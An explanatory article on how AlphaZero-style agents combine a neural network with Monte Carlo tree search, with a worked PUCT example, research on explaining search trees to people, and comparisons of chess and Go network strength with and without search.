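# How much a search tree explains in AlphaZero-style agents

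## How does an AlphaZero-style agent choose a move?

An AlphaZero-style agent plays board games by pairing a neural network with a tree search. The network learns from games the agent plays against itself. Given a position, it returns a probability for each legal move and a number that estimates who will win. The search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses these outputs to grow a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time and concentrating on the lines that score well. The agent then plays the move that the search visited most often. AlphaZero itself is a program for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go that the AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017. The open-source programs Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) and KataGo, which plays Go, work the same way.

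Earlier chess programs also combined a search with an evaluation. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) traces that design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also finds it in Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote these programs' evaluations by hand, as weighted lists of features such as material and king safety. Go programs built on MCTS, which appeared in 2006, reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo then combined MCTS with neural networks that had first learned to predict human experts' moves, and it beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) stopped training on human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. In *Mastering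 Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then dropped the parts of the method that only suited Go and ran the result, AlphaZero, on chess, shogi and Go.

### The network's two outputs

For a position s, the network computes a pair (p, v), where p is a list of move probabilities and v is a single number between −1 and +1.

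A move's prior, written P(s,a) for move a in position s, is the probability the network gives it before any search. AlphaZero's chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

The number v estimates the result of the game for the player to move, where +1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. When the search first reaches a position, that position is a leaf, or tip, of the tree, and v is its leaf evaluation. Because v is an expectation, different prospects can give the same value. For example, 65 wins and 35 losses in 100 games give a value of 0.30, as do 30 wins and 70 draws. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, its network distinguishes these cases by outputting separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The search still uses a single number, which in the simplest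 version is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss.

The network computes both p and v in a single pass through shared layers. In the chess network that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, twenty layers, each producing 16,384 numbers, feed a small "policy head" that computes p and a small "value head" that computes v. Neither head outputs an explanation of its numbers.

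### One simulation

The tree has the current position at its root. Each node is a position, and each branch leaving it is a legal move. For every branch, the program stores the prior P(s,a), the visit count N(s,a), the sum W(s,a) of the values backed up through it, and their average Q(s,a).

A simulation is one pass down this tree to a new position. It has four steps:

1. Select. Starting at the root, the program picks a move by a fixed formula, the PUCT rule, goes to the position that follows, and picks again, until it arrives at a position that it has not yet evaluated.
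2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree with all its legal moves, each with a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy output supplies the priors for the new branches, and the value output is the leaf evaluation. If the game has ended there, the rules supply the exact result and the network plays no part.
4. Back up. It carries the value back to the root along the same path. At each move on the path it adds one to the visit count, adds the value to the total and recomputes the average. The sign flips from one level to the next, because a position worth +0.30 to White is worth −0.30 to Black.

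The search budget is the number of simulations the program runs for one move. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

The name "Monte Carlo" is left over from older programs, which judged a new position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts and relied on the network's estimate alone. In AlphaZero, every judgement in the search starts as an output of the network, except where the search applies the rules of the game. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), AlphaZero uses the rules in three places within the tree: to compute the position that follows a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise a finished game.

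### The PUCT rule

PUCT stands for "predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position on the way down, the program computes this score for every legal move and follows the move with the highest:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

- Q(s,a) is the average of the values that have come back through move a, from the point of view of the player to move in s.
- P(s,a) is the prior of move a.
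- N(s,a) is the visit count of move a.
- N(s) is the visit count of the position s itself.
- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration against results so far.

The term Q(s,a) favours moves that have scored well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior from the network and few visits so far. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus by raising the denominator, while each visit to another move increases the bonus slightly by raising √N(s). The priors therefore determine almost all of the search's choices early on, and the average scores in Q(s,a) become the main influence as the number of simulations grows.

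N(s) includes the visit in which the network first evaluated s, so it equals 1 plus the visits to all the moves from s. The formula in the AlphaGo Zero paper has only the sum of the move visits under the square root. Without the extra 1, the bonus is zero for every move before the first simulation, so the priors cannot break the tie.

The published versions also differ in c. In AlphaZero, c grows slowly with the number of visits, as c = 1.25 + log((1 + N(s) + 19,652)/19,652). It reaches 1.29 after 800 visits, so a fixed 1.25 is a close approximation for a search of training length, but it reaches 5.2 after a million. *AlphaViT* (2024), a later design that plays several games on boards of different sizes, keeps c constant. The formula descends from a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, to which Christopher Rosin added a predictor in 2011, and not from a theory of good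 play. In the university lecture *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, Straka (2024) remarks that DeepMind's papers never discuss why the exploration term has its present form, and that they give the constants without published experiments to support them.

### Why Q is an average

Suppose move a has had n visits, and the values that came back, all from the point of view of the player choosing a, were v₁, v₂, …, vₙ. The backup step added each to the total, so W(s,a) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ. Dividing by the visit count gives

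Q(s,a) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

A move's Q is the mean of the n values returned by simulations through it, so a new value v changes it to (n·Q + v)/(n + 1). Each value is either the network's evaluation of a leaf below the move or the exact result of a game that ended there. If two simulations through a move returned network estimates of 0.20 and 0.40, and two more reached checkmate and returned +1 each, then Q = 2.60/4 = 0.65.

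The search counts the network's evaluation of an unfinished position only once, because the next simulation to reach that position continues to a deeper one. Every simulation that reaches a finished game adds its exact result again, because there is nothing deeper to search. Near the end of a game, these known results can outweigh the network's estimates. In an opening, the search may not reach any finished games, and Q then contains only the network's estimates.

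Classical chess programs combine values by minimax. They assume each player chooses the best continuation available, and the root takes the value of the resulting line. AlphaZero averages the values instead. In their 2017 paper on chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network makes occasional large errors, and that minimax carries the largest of them straight to the root, while errors inside an average tend to cancel. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, so averaging more positions of one type does not help if the network misjudges them all in the same way.

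A move's average value includes lines that a sensible opponent would avoid. The selection step reduces their effect by applying the PUCT rule for whichever player is to move, so the opponent's strongest replies get most of the visits and count most in the average. The average converges to the minimax value with unlimited simulations, but after a few hundred it may still be noticeably different.

### Eight simulations by hand

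Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives move A a prior of 0.60, move B 0.35 and move C 0.05. Let c = 1.25, and let Q be 0 for any unvisited move. All values are from the point of view of the player to move at the root.

Before the first simulation, N(s) = 1 and every Q is 0, so each move's score is just its bonus. A scores 1.25 × 0.60 × 1/1 = 0.750, B scores 0.438 and C scores 0.063. The simulation therefore follows A, and the network values the resulting position at +0.10.

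Now N(s) = 2. A's score is its average plus a halved bonus, 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.60 × 1.414/2 = 0.630. B's score, still without a visit, has risen to 1.25 × 0.35 × 1.414 = 0.619. A has the higher score, so it gets another visit. This simulation reaches a position after A and a reply by the opponent, which the network values at −0.30. A's average drops to (0.10 − 0.30)/2 = −0.10.

At the third simulation A scores −0.10 + 0.75 × 1.732/3 = 0.333, against 0.758 for B, and the search switches. The full run looks like this:

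| Simulation | N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited | Value returned | New average of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.438 | 0.063 | A | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.088 | A | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.758 | 0.108 | B | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.638 | 0.125 | B | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.459 | 0.576 | 0.140 | B | +0.25 | +0.25 |
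| 6 | 6 | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.153 | B | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.561 | 0.482 | 0.165 | A | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.330 | 0.497 | 0.177 | B | +0.25 | +0.25 |

Move A ends with three visits, B with five and C with none, so the agent plays B. The network on its own ranked A first by a wide margin. The search changed that choice because the same network rated the positions one or two moves beyond A worse than the position directly after A.

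In simulation 7, the search chose A because of the bonus, although A had a worse average than B (−0.10 against +0.25). B's bonus had shrunk a lot over its four visits, while A's had not. The simulation returned −0.40 for A, and the search went back to B.

The table also shows how an average value can differ from a minimax value. A's average of −0.20 still includes the early +0.10, although later visits have superseded it. Minimax over the same positions would give A a value of −0.40, whether the third visit tried a different reply or went one move deeper after the earlier reply. Both methods choose B here.

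The search never simulated C, so C's prior of 0.05 was the only information about it used in choosing B. With a larger budget, C would get its first visit on simulation 32 if A and B kept returning their averages.

The starting value for unvisited moves is also a choice, and it varies between programs. In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), an unvisited move counts as a loss (−1). With only that setting changed in the example, simulations 3 and 4 would both have gone to A, and the search would have discovered B later. Lc0 starts an unvisited move at the average value of its parent position and subtracts an amount that grows with the priors already explored, on the assumption that untried moves are probably worse than tried ones. The Lc0 developers describe AlphaZero's own starting value of 0 as a draw. DeepMind's pseudocode, which the programmer erenon posted a copy of as *Pseudo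 code of Alpha Zero* (2018), also uses 0, but its values run from 0 to 1, so 0 means a loss. Anyone reading a tree needs to know which convention produced it, since the same network can leave different moves unexplored under different conventions.

### From visit counts to a move

Once the budget runs out, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s,b)^(1/τ)

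The sum runs over all legal moves b, and τ is a "temperature". With τ = 1, the probabilities are each move's share of the visits, here 0.375 for A, 0.625 for B and 0 for C. As τ approaches zero, the setting used for serious play, all the probability moves to the most visited move. The visit count is a steadier guide than the average value Q. A move with one visit can have a high Q because of a single mistaken evaluation, but it can collect many visits only if its Q stays high as the search goes deeper.

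### How the network learns from the search

The network begins with random weights, so its first priors and evaluations are useless. AlphaZero improves them by playing against itself, running 800 simulations for every move. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picks each move at random in proportion to the visit counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%, so that moves with a low prior sometimes get a visit.

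Every position in a finished game yields a training example with two targets. The target for the policy is π, the distribution of visits. The target for the value is z, the result of the game from the point of view of the player to move: +1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term shrinks as the network's estimate approaches the actual result. The sum shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach the visit shares. In the worked example the policy part of the loss is −0.375 log 0.60 − 0.625 log 0.35 = 0.85. It would fall to its minimum of 0.66 if the network gave A 0.375 and B 0.625 from the outset. After enough such examples the network will tend to put B first in similar positions without any search. The target for C is zero, so training also pushes the prior of C further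 down, on the basis of a search that never tried it.

The improved network then guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, call the search a "policy improvement operator" because the visit counts usually select much stronger moves than the priors do, which gives the network a better player to imitate. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) makes explicit that the search improves on the policy only while its value estimates are accurate enough. The value output has less data to learn from than the policy output, because a game of 80 moves gives 80 visit distributions but only one result, which all 80 positions share.

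DeepMind trained the chess version for 700,000 steps on 44 million such games, which took about nine hours on several thousand specialised processors. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., *Science*, December 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It evaluated about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish evaluated 60 million. The difference is a fair measure of how much the network's priors narrow the search.

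### Elo ratings

Researchers compare versions of these agents by Elo rating, a scale from tournament chess on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, the expected score of player a against player b is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

where R_a and R_b are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. DeepMind's papers print the formula with the exponential function instead of a power of ten. That version would turn a 200-point lead into only 62%, which conflicts with the 75% that Silver and colleagues quote for it, so the power of ten is evidently what they meant.

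In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, reached 4,858. The 327-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. That is close to the result of a separate match with two hours for each player, in which AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the scale works differently in games such as chess and Go. Strong chess programs often draw, which pulls their scores towards one half and shrinks the rating gaps between them. Ratings based on games between successive versions of one program are also too high, so DeepMind included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals to tie its Go scale to human players.

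### The question

A figure in the *Science* paper shows a real search, in which AlphaZero is playing White against Stockfish and choosing its 30th move. It shows the ten most visited positions in the tree after 100 simulations, after 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each position has an estimated value and a circle whose thickness marks its share of the visits. AlphaZero considers the pawn move c6 but eventually plays a different pawn move, d5. A chess player can follow these lines move by move, and a programmer with the stored visit counts and priors could recompute every PUCT score behind them, as in the table above.

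The network produced the priors and leaf evaluations used in those scores, and the tree doesn't record how. McGrath and colleagues studied the network and left the tree search calculations for other work. An explanation of why AlphaZero played d5 would have to cover both the network and the search. Which parts of this computation can a person read, and how much of the decision do those parts account for?

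## What can a person read off the search tree?

When AlphaZero's search ends, its tree holds every line it explored, along with the priors, visit counts and values. A reader can see how many simulations went into each line and compare its average value with those of the other lines.

The usual summary of the tree is the principal variation, which starts with the most visited move at the root, follows the most visited reply, and continues this way until the tree ends. The second move in this line is the predicted reply. Later moves rest on fewer simulations, so they are weaker evidence of what will happen. Grandmasters have taken new ideas from AlphaZero's lines.

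The stored visit counts are totals, so they don't show when a move became the most visited. In the AlphaZero game against Stockfish, the search's switch from favoring c6 to favoring d5 is visible only because DeepMind published snapshots of the search at several budgets.

### Asking "why" and "why not"

Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, proposed a set of questions that a user could put to a search. They built prototypes for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough, in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. Three of the questions use only the finished tree:

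- Why this move? The program shows the principal variation with the main alternatives at each step. It also tells the user which alternatives are clearly worse and which could be just as good.
- Why not that move? The program sets the expected line after its own move beside the expected line after the user's move. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation, because it compares the decision with a specific alternative.
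- What would you play in this future position? The user walks to any position in the tree and asks the first two questions there.

To answer a question, the program keeps only the few relevant positions in the tree. It then summarises the branches below them in terms a player knows, such as which pieces are likely to survive.

Most programs in this line of research use plain MCTS without a neural network. They play each new position out to the end, so each value comes from a finished game that the program can describe. The Connect Four prototype, for example, counts which rows of four each side completed in the simulated games after a move. An AlphaZero-style agent doesn't play positions out to the end. A person can read its visit counts, averages and lines in the same way, but a summary of its tree can only describe positions inside the tree.

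It is harder to tell from the tree why the program rejected a move, because a selective search spends little effort on the moves it rejects. In the eight-simulation example, the evidence against move A comes from three visits, and the tree contains no evidence against move C. Baier and Kaisers therefore let the user request extra simulations for a neglected move and see whether the recommendation changes. The user can also fix the opponent's reply to a move and have the program search again.

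An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, made such questions precise. Their planner assigns passengers to the vehicles of a public transport service. The explainer translates each question into computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures. "Will the passenger be picked up on time?" becomes

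AG (t_est ≤ t_p + t_a),

where t_est is the estimated time, t_p the requested pick-up time and t_a the allowed delay. A means "on every path" and G means "at every point along the path". The program checks the formula at each node, collects the violations and fills in a text template. One such text reports an average delay of 23 minutes, a range of 19 to 27 minutes, and a missed deadline in about 10% of cases.

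When a user asks why another vehicle did not get the passenger, the program first looks for broken rules, such as too many people on board. If it finds none, it compares how efficient the two plans are. If the search barely explored the alternative, the program resumes the search from that point before it answers. These answers describe the tree exactly, but they are not exact about the world because "every path" means only the paths the search simulated, about 150 futures in the example above.

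### Proven results and estimates

Some values in a game tree are certain, because the result of a finished game can determine the values of earlier positions. A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent. It is a proven loss if every legal move leads to a proven win for the opponent. Some draws can be proven in the same way, and all other values are estimates.

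Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, used this distinction in a program that writes a short text about each move it plays. The program runs in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, and uses no game-specific knowledge. For each branch, it can store the worst and best results still possible, which start at −1 and +1. The result is certain once the two are equal.

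In one Breakthrough position, the program chose a move with an average value of 0.46 from 204 visits over another with an average of 0.39 from 155 visits. The bounds showed that the first move was a forced win in two turns and the second was still undecided, whereas the averages alone suggest only a modest preference. In a Connect Four position, one of the rejected moves was a proven loss, although its average of +0.20 from five visits looks slightly favourable.

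AlphaZero's basic record has no such bounds. A forced mate appears in it only as an average that rises towards +1 as more simulations reach the end of the game. A reader can still reconstruct the proof if the tree contains every legal reply by the losing side. Otherwise, the win remains an estimate.

### Why the move with the highest average may lose out

Kowalski and colleagues' most instructive example comes from Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The program had 221 legal moves and chose K12, with an estimated win probability of 54.91%. According to its explanation, 95 other moves had higher estimates. The best of them, M14, was 45.09 percentage points higher, so it had won every simulated game in which the program tried it.

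The program chose K12 because it was using a second statistic. This statistic also credits a move with simulated games in which the player made it later, so it gathers data much faster than the ordinary average. K12 had 1,111 visits but 1,923 games by the second count. M14 was 2.94% worse by that measure, and according to the output of Kowalski and colleagues' program, this influenced the result.

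A perfect score is a warning sign in such a tree, because winning every one of a handful of random-looking games is very little evidence that a move is good. The search ran 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on K12, which left an average of about 16 for each of the other 220 moves. The program's text nevertheless describes 89 moves as "highly likely" wins in a position that it also calls balanced. These descriptions contradict each other, since a player with even one winning move has a winning position. The text correctly identifies the statistic that decided the move, but it overstates what averages over a few games show.

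The second statistic depends on played-out games, so AlphaZero-style agents don't have it, but their network's priors cause a similar complication because they also direct visits towards some moves and away from others. The move chosen also doesn't always have the highest average. In a position from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, Kowalski and colleagues' program played a move with 4,922 visits, although another move with fewer visits had an average 0.02 percentage points higher. AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it would make the same choice. Explaining a move by its average value alone will therefore sometimes give the wrong reason.

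### Separating the values inside an average

In an AlphaZero-style tree, a reader can undo the averaging that mixes strong replies with weak ones. The total stored for a move a is made up of the network's evaluation of the position s′ that follows and everything that came back through the replies. Subtracting the replies leaves the evaluation. The sign flips between the two levels, so the subtraction becomes an addition:

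evaluation of s′ = W(s,a) + Σ W(s′,b),

where the sum runs over the opponent's replies b, and the result is from the point of view of the player who chose a.

In the eight-simulation example, the three simulations of move A returned +0.10, −0.30 and −0.40, so W = −0.60. If the last two simulations tried different replies, the totals for those replies are +0.30 and +0.40 from the opponent's side. Adding these to W gives −0.60 + 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.10, the network's evaluation of the position after A. Repeating this throughout the tree recovers every network evaluation, which the reader can then combine by minimax instead of averaging.

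This works only if each position has one parent. Programs that merge identical positions reached by different move orders have to store the evaluations separately. Either way, the reader gets the number +0.10 but not the reason for it.

### Shrinking the tree

The most obvious obstacle to reading a search tree is its size. At the speed AlphaZero reached against Stockfish, one minute of search produces up to 3.6 million positions. *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI* (Bustin and Goldman, 2024) addresses this problem for an AlphaZero-type planner that drives a simulated car. It also notes a second obstacle, that the useful information is spread over all the nodes.

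Their method begins by measuring the shape of the tree. At each node, the shares of visits that went to the different moves act as probabilities. The entropy of a list of probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, is zero if one move took all the visits, and it is highest if the moves shared them equally. For a whole tree, the entropy is

H(tree) = H(root) + Σ pⱼ H(subtree j),

where pⱼ is the share of visits that went to move j. In the eight-simulation example, the root's shares of 0.375 and 0.625 give 0.95 bits. A low total means that the search settled on a narrow line, and a high total means that it kept several options open. The program can update these values during the search at little cost.

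To shrink the tree, Bustin and Goldman remove whole branches so as to maximise

H(tree) − β · log₂|A| · n,

where n is the number of nodes, |A| is the number of possible actions and β sets the price of each node. The number of possible combinations of cuts is too large to check, so the program makes the best cut it can find at each node.

With a low penalty, this removed an average of 61% of the nodes and only 6% of the entropy across 244 trees from a scenario in which the car merges into traffic. Doubling the penalty removed 66% of the nodes and 34% of the entropy.

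The low-price setting also shortened the main line by 47%, probably because a stretch of the tree in which the search always chose the same move has zero entropy. Cutting such a stretch removes nodes with almost no loss under the measure. That suits a summary of where the search varied its choice of move. In chess, however, the end of a forced line is often the reason for playing its first move, so an explanation would have to exempt the main line from this kind of cut.

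The trees that Bustin and Goldman print also show that a search can have little evidence about the alternatives. In one tree with 100 visits, the action "no change" received 80, and five other actions shared 19. In another, the only evidence against moving right was a single visit with a value of −50.

### Do the explanations help people?

User testing is scarce. Baier and Kaisers had not tested their proposal on users when they published it. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search*, asked 22 people to rate explanations for SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears groups of same-coloured blocks. Most participants were AI experts but novices at the game.

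The study compared nine types of explanation. They used either search statistics, features of the board, or both. They also drew on the recommended move alone, on its alternatives, or on the expected sequence of moves. The average ratings for usefulness, out of 5, were:

| Source of the explanation | Move alone | Compared with alternatives | Expected sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search statistics | 2.05 | 2.77 | 2.59 |
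| Board features | 3.59 | 3.86 | 3.91 |
| Both | 2.95 | 4.00 | 3.55 |

People gave the lowest rating to an explanation that only stated that a move had the highest score and how many visits it had received, which is the information a search tree supplies most directly. They preferred to hear that a move creates larger groups of blocks, which is a fact about the board.

Sironi and colleagues also included a deliberately misleading explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for a rejected one. It scored 3.45 for usefulness, higher than any explanation based on statistics alone. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough. Such ratings therefore measure whether people like an explanation, and are poor evidence that anyone has understood the search.

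The same caution applies to the larger study by An and colleagues, in which 82 people rated three kinds of explanation for five vehicle assignments: written answers, a map of the vehicles, and a detailed picture of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The written answers rated highest on all four criteria. The picture of the tree scored below the map on understandability and satisfaction, although about 60% of the participants knew at least the basics of MCTS. People's understanding of it also didn't improve markedly over the five scenarios. Seeing the search tree in detail evidently isn't enough for most readers to understand it.

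### Language models as narrators

Written answers do better than pictures of trees, so several groups have used language models to write them. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the logical checks and used a language model to interpret the question and phrase the answer. They tested the system on 620 questions with an automatic measure of factual consistency. Adding the framework raised Llama 3.1's score from 26% to 68% and a GPT model's from 42% to 72%.

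In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the recorded statistics directly instead of using logic. The system also runs more simulations when the tree has too little evidence for an answer. On 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery grid, 15 answers mentioned all the required evidence.

An answer can mention the evidence and still be inconsistent and incomplete, as the example that Lu and colleagues print shows. It gives a high risk of 34.1% as the reason the agent avoided moving down, but a few lines later it puts that risk at 78.4%. The risk of the chosen move was 58.4%. The answer also leaves out one of the four possible moves.

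Another approach is to describe how an agent tends to play. Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026), in *M2-PALE*, recorded 100 games for each side of a checkers program with three pieces a side. They extracted a model of its typical sequences of moves and had GPT-5 explain the program's choices from that model. The logs contain only the moves the program played, not those it considered, so they are weak evidence of why it rejected a particular alternative. Qian and colleagues plan to test whether the explanations help people win more games against the program, which would be a better measure than ratings.

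*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) presents a way to catch false statements in chess commentary by language models. It splits the commentary into single claims and checks the factual ones with chess software. This can show that a comment such as "the knight is undefended" is true of the position, but not whether the undefended knight had anything to do with the agent's choice. Checking that would require comparing the commentary with the search that produced the move.

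## How strong is the network without the search?

The most direct way to find out what the search adds is to turn it off and let the network play alone. The program can use the raw policy, running the network once and playing the move with the highest prior. It can also use the value output, running the network on the position after each legal move and choosing the move that gives the opponent the lowest value. Researchers call both methods "searchless", although playing by value is a search one move deep and produces a short list of moves and values that a person can read.

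### Go

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives the raw network an Elo rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program's 5,185. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so the odds against the raw network are

10^(2,130/400) ≈ 211,000 to 1.

By this formula, the raw network would score about one point in 211,000 games against the full program.

Nobody has played that match. The estimate depends on a chain of opponents between the two, including AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, and assumes that strength is transitive, so that margins add up along the chain. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this assumption the central limitation of Elo ratings because it can fail completely in games like rock-paper-scissors. The gap is strong evidence that the search matters a lot, but the figure of 211,000 is an extrapolation.

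The raw network was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the professional Fan Hui. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a similar estimate for a late KataGo network. Without search, that network won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network that used 1,600 simulations per move, which puts it about 823 points behind. Further comparisons link the older network to ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. This gives the late network a rating of about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, on a list of human professionals where the best player had 3,845.

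### Chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in one tournament, both with and without search, in which each pair of players played 400 games. They also tested the programs on 10,000 chess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

| Program | Measure | Raw policy | Value output only | 400 simulations per move |
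|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | Rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search added 566 Elo points to Leela's raw policy, so the raw policy would score about 4% against the full program. For AlphaZero, search added 693 points, and the raw policy would score about 2%. These gaps are much smaller than the one in Go, partly because the search budget was 400 simulations, far fewer than DeepMind's hardware could run in five seconds. Draws also narrow the rating gaps between strong chess programs.

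Both programs played better by value than by policy, which means that the network's two outputs often disagree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 difficult puzzles that Leela's raw policy gets wrong even though an earlier layer of the network favoured the right move. In 97% of them, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's move, so looking one move ahead would have been enough to choose correctly between the two.

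Ruoss and colleagues' own network was a transformer, the type used in language models, with 270 million parameters. It is not an AlphaZero-style agent, because it did not learn from self-play. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, and trained the network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion win percentages. To choose a move, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted win percentage.

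The transformer scored 2299 in the tournament, level with Leela's raw policy, and solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Stockfish, which it was trained to imitate, scored 2711 at 50 milliseconds per legal move. The network therefore learned much of what Stockfish's search had found, but it does not output the lines that Stockfish examined. A reader trying to understand why it preferred a move would have only its predicted win percentages.

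The network's main practical weakness was in winning positions. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced mate as a 100% win, so the network could not distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. For games against people and bots, the researchers added a rule that consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, so the program had some help from search when it was close to winning.

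### Newer Leela networks

Leela's raw policy has become stronger since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares a Leela transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input with an older convolutional network of about the same size. The ratings are on a scale fixed by giving Ruoss and colleagues' transformer its earlier rating of 2299. The Leela transformer scored 2374 with its raw policy and 2466 by value, while the convolutional network scored 2096 and 2168.

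Two smaller transformers also played in both tournaments. They scored 2025 and 2259 in the earlier one and 2044 and 2257 in the later one, so the scales are close enough for a rough comparison. The new Leela network playing by value, which looks only one move ahead, is about as strong (2466) as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (2470). The Leela network's raw policy, which uses a single pass of the network per move, is about 100 points weaker.

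Monroe and colleagues then put both networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. The new network added 112, 111 and 105 points. That is a large gain for a top engine. Stockfish gained about 46 points in a similar test over the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela's gain is still well below the new network's lead of almost 300 points without search. Some of the difference must come from draws, which made up about half of these games. The search may also correct many of the errors that made the older network weaker on its own. The match results do not show how much each effect contributes.

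### Ratings that do not share a scale

Many claims about searchless chess use ratings from Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo, and gives each player a separate rating for each time format. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the average rating on the site was 1525, and about 10% of players were above 2000. A player's rating reflects results against the people or programs that player faced on the site.

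A network's rating can depend heavily on its opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer had a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which the researchers call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against bots. They suggest three possible reasons. People often resign lost positions where bots would play on, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. People and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

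The same network can also get different ratings on the same site. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report a rating of over 2600 for Leela's raw policy. Sandmann and colleagues tested the same network on Lichess and obtained 2099 in blitz, 2237 in rapid and 2306 in bullet, the fastest format. To vary the openings, their bots picked their first five moves at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, which probably lowered their ratings somewhat. When Sandmann and colleagues used that method for every move of a tournament, the network's rating fell from 2268 to 1367, so the strength of a raw policy depends heavily on always playing its top move.

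Engine rating lists use another scale. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from the Computer Chess Rating Lists on 19 April 2026. Leela was rated 2858 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, but the gap of almost 600 points can't be read as improvement in the engine, because the two lists have different opponents, time limits and starting points. The difference between a Lichess rating and an engine-list rating is equally meaningless.

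Small matches are also weak evidence of playing strength. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the raw policy of BT4, a recent Leela network, beat a human player rated above 2100 by five games to none. A player with only a 55% chance of winning each game would still win five in a row about one time in twenty.

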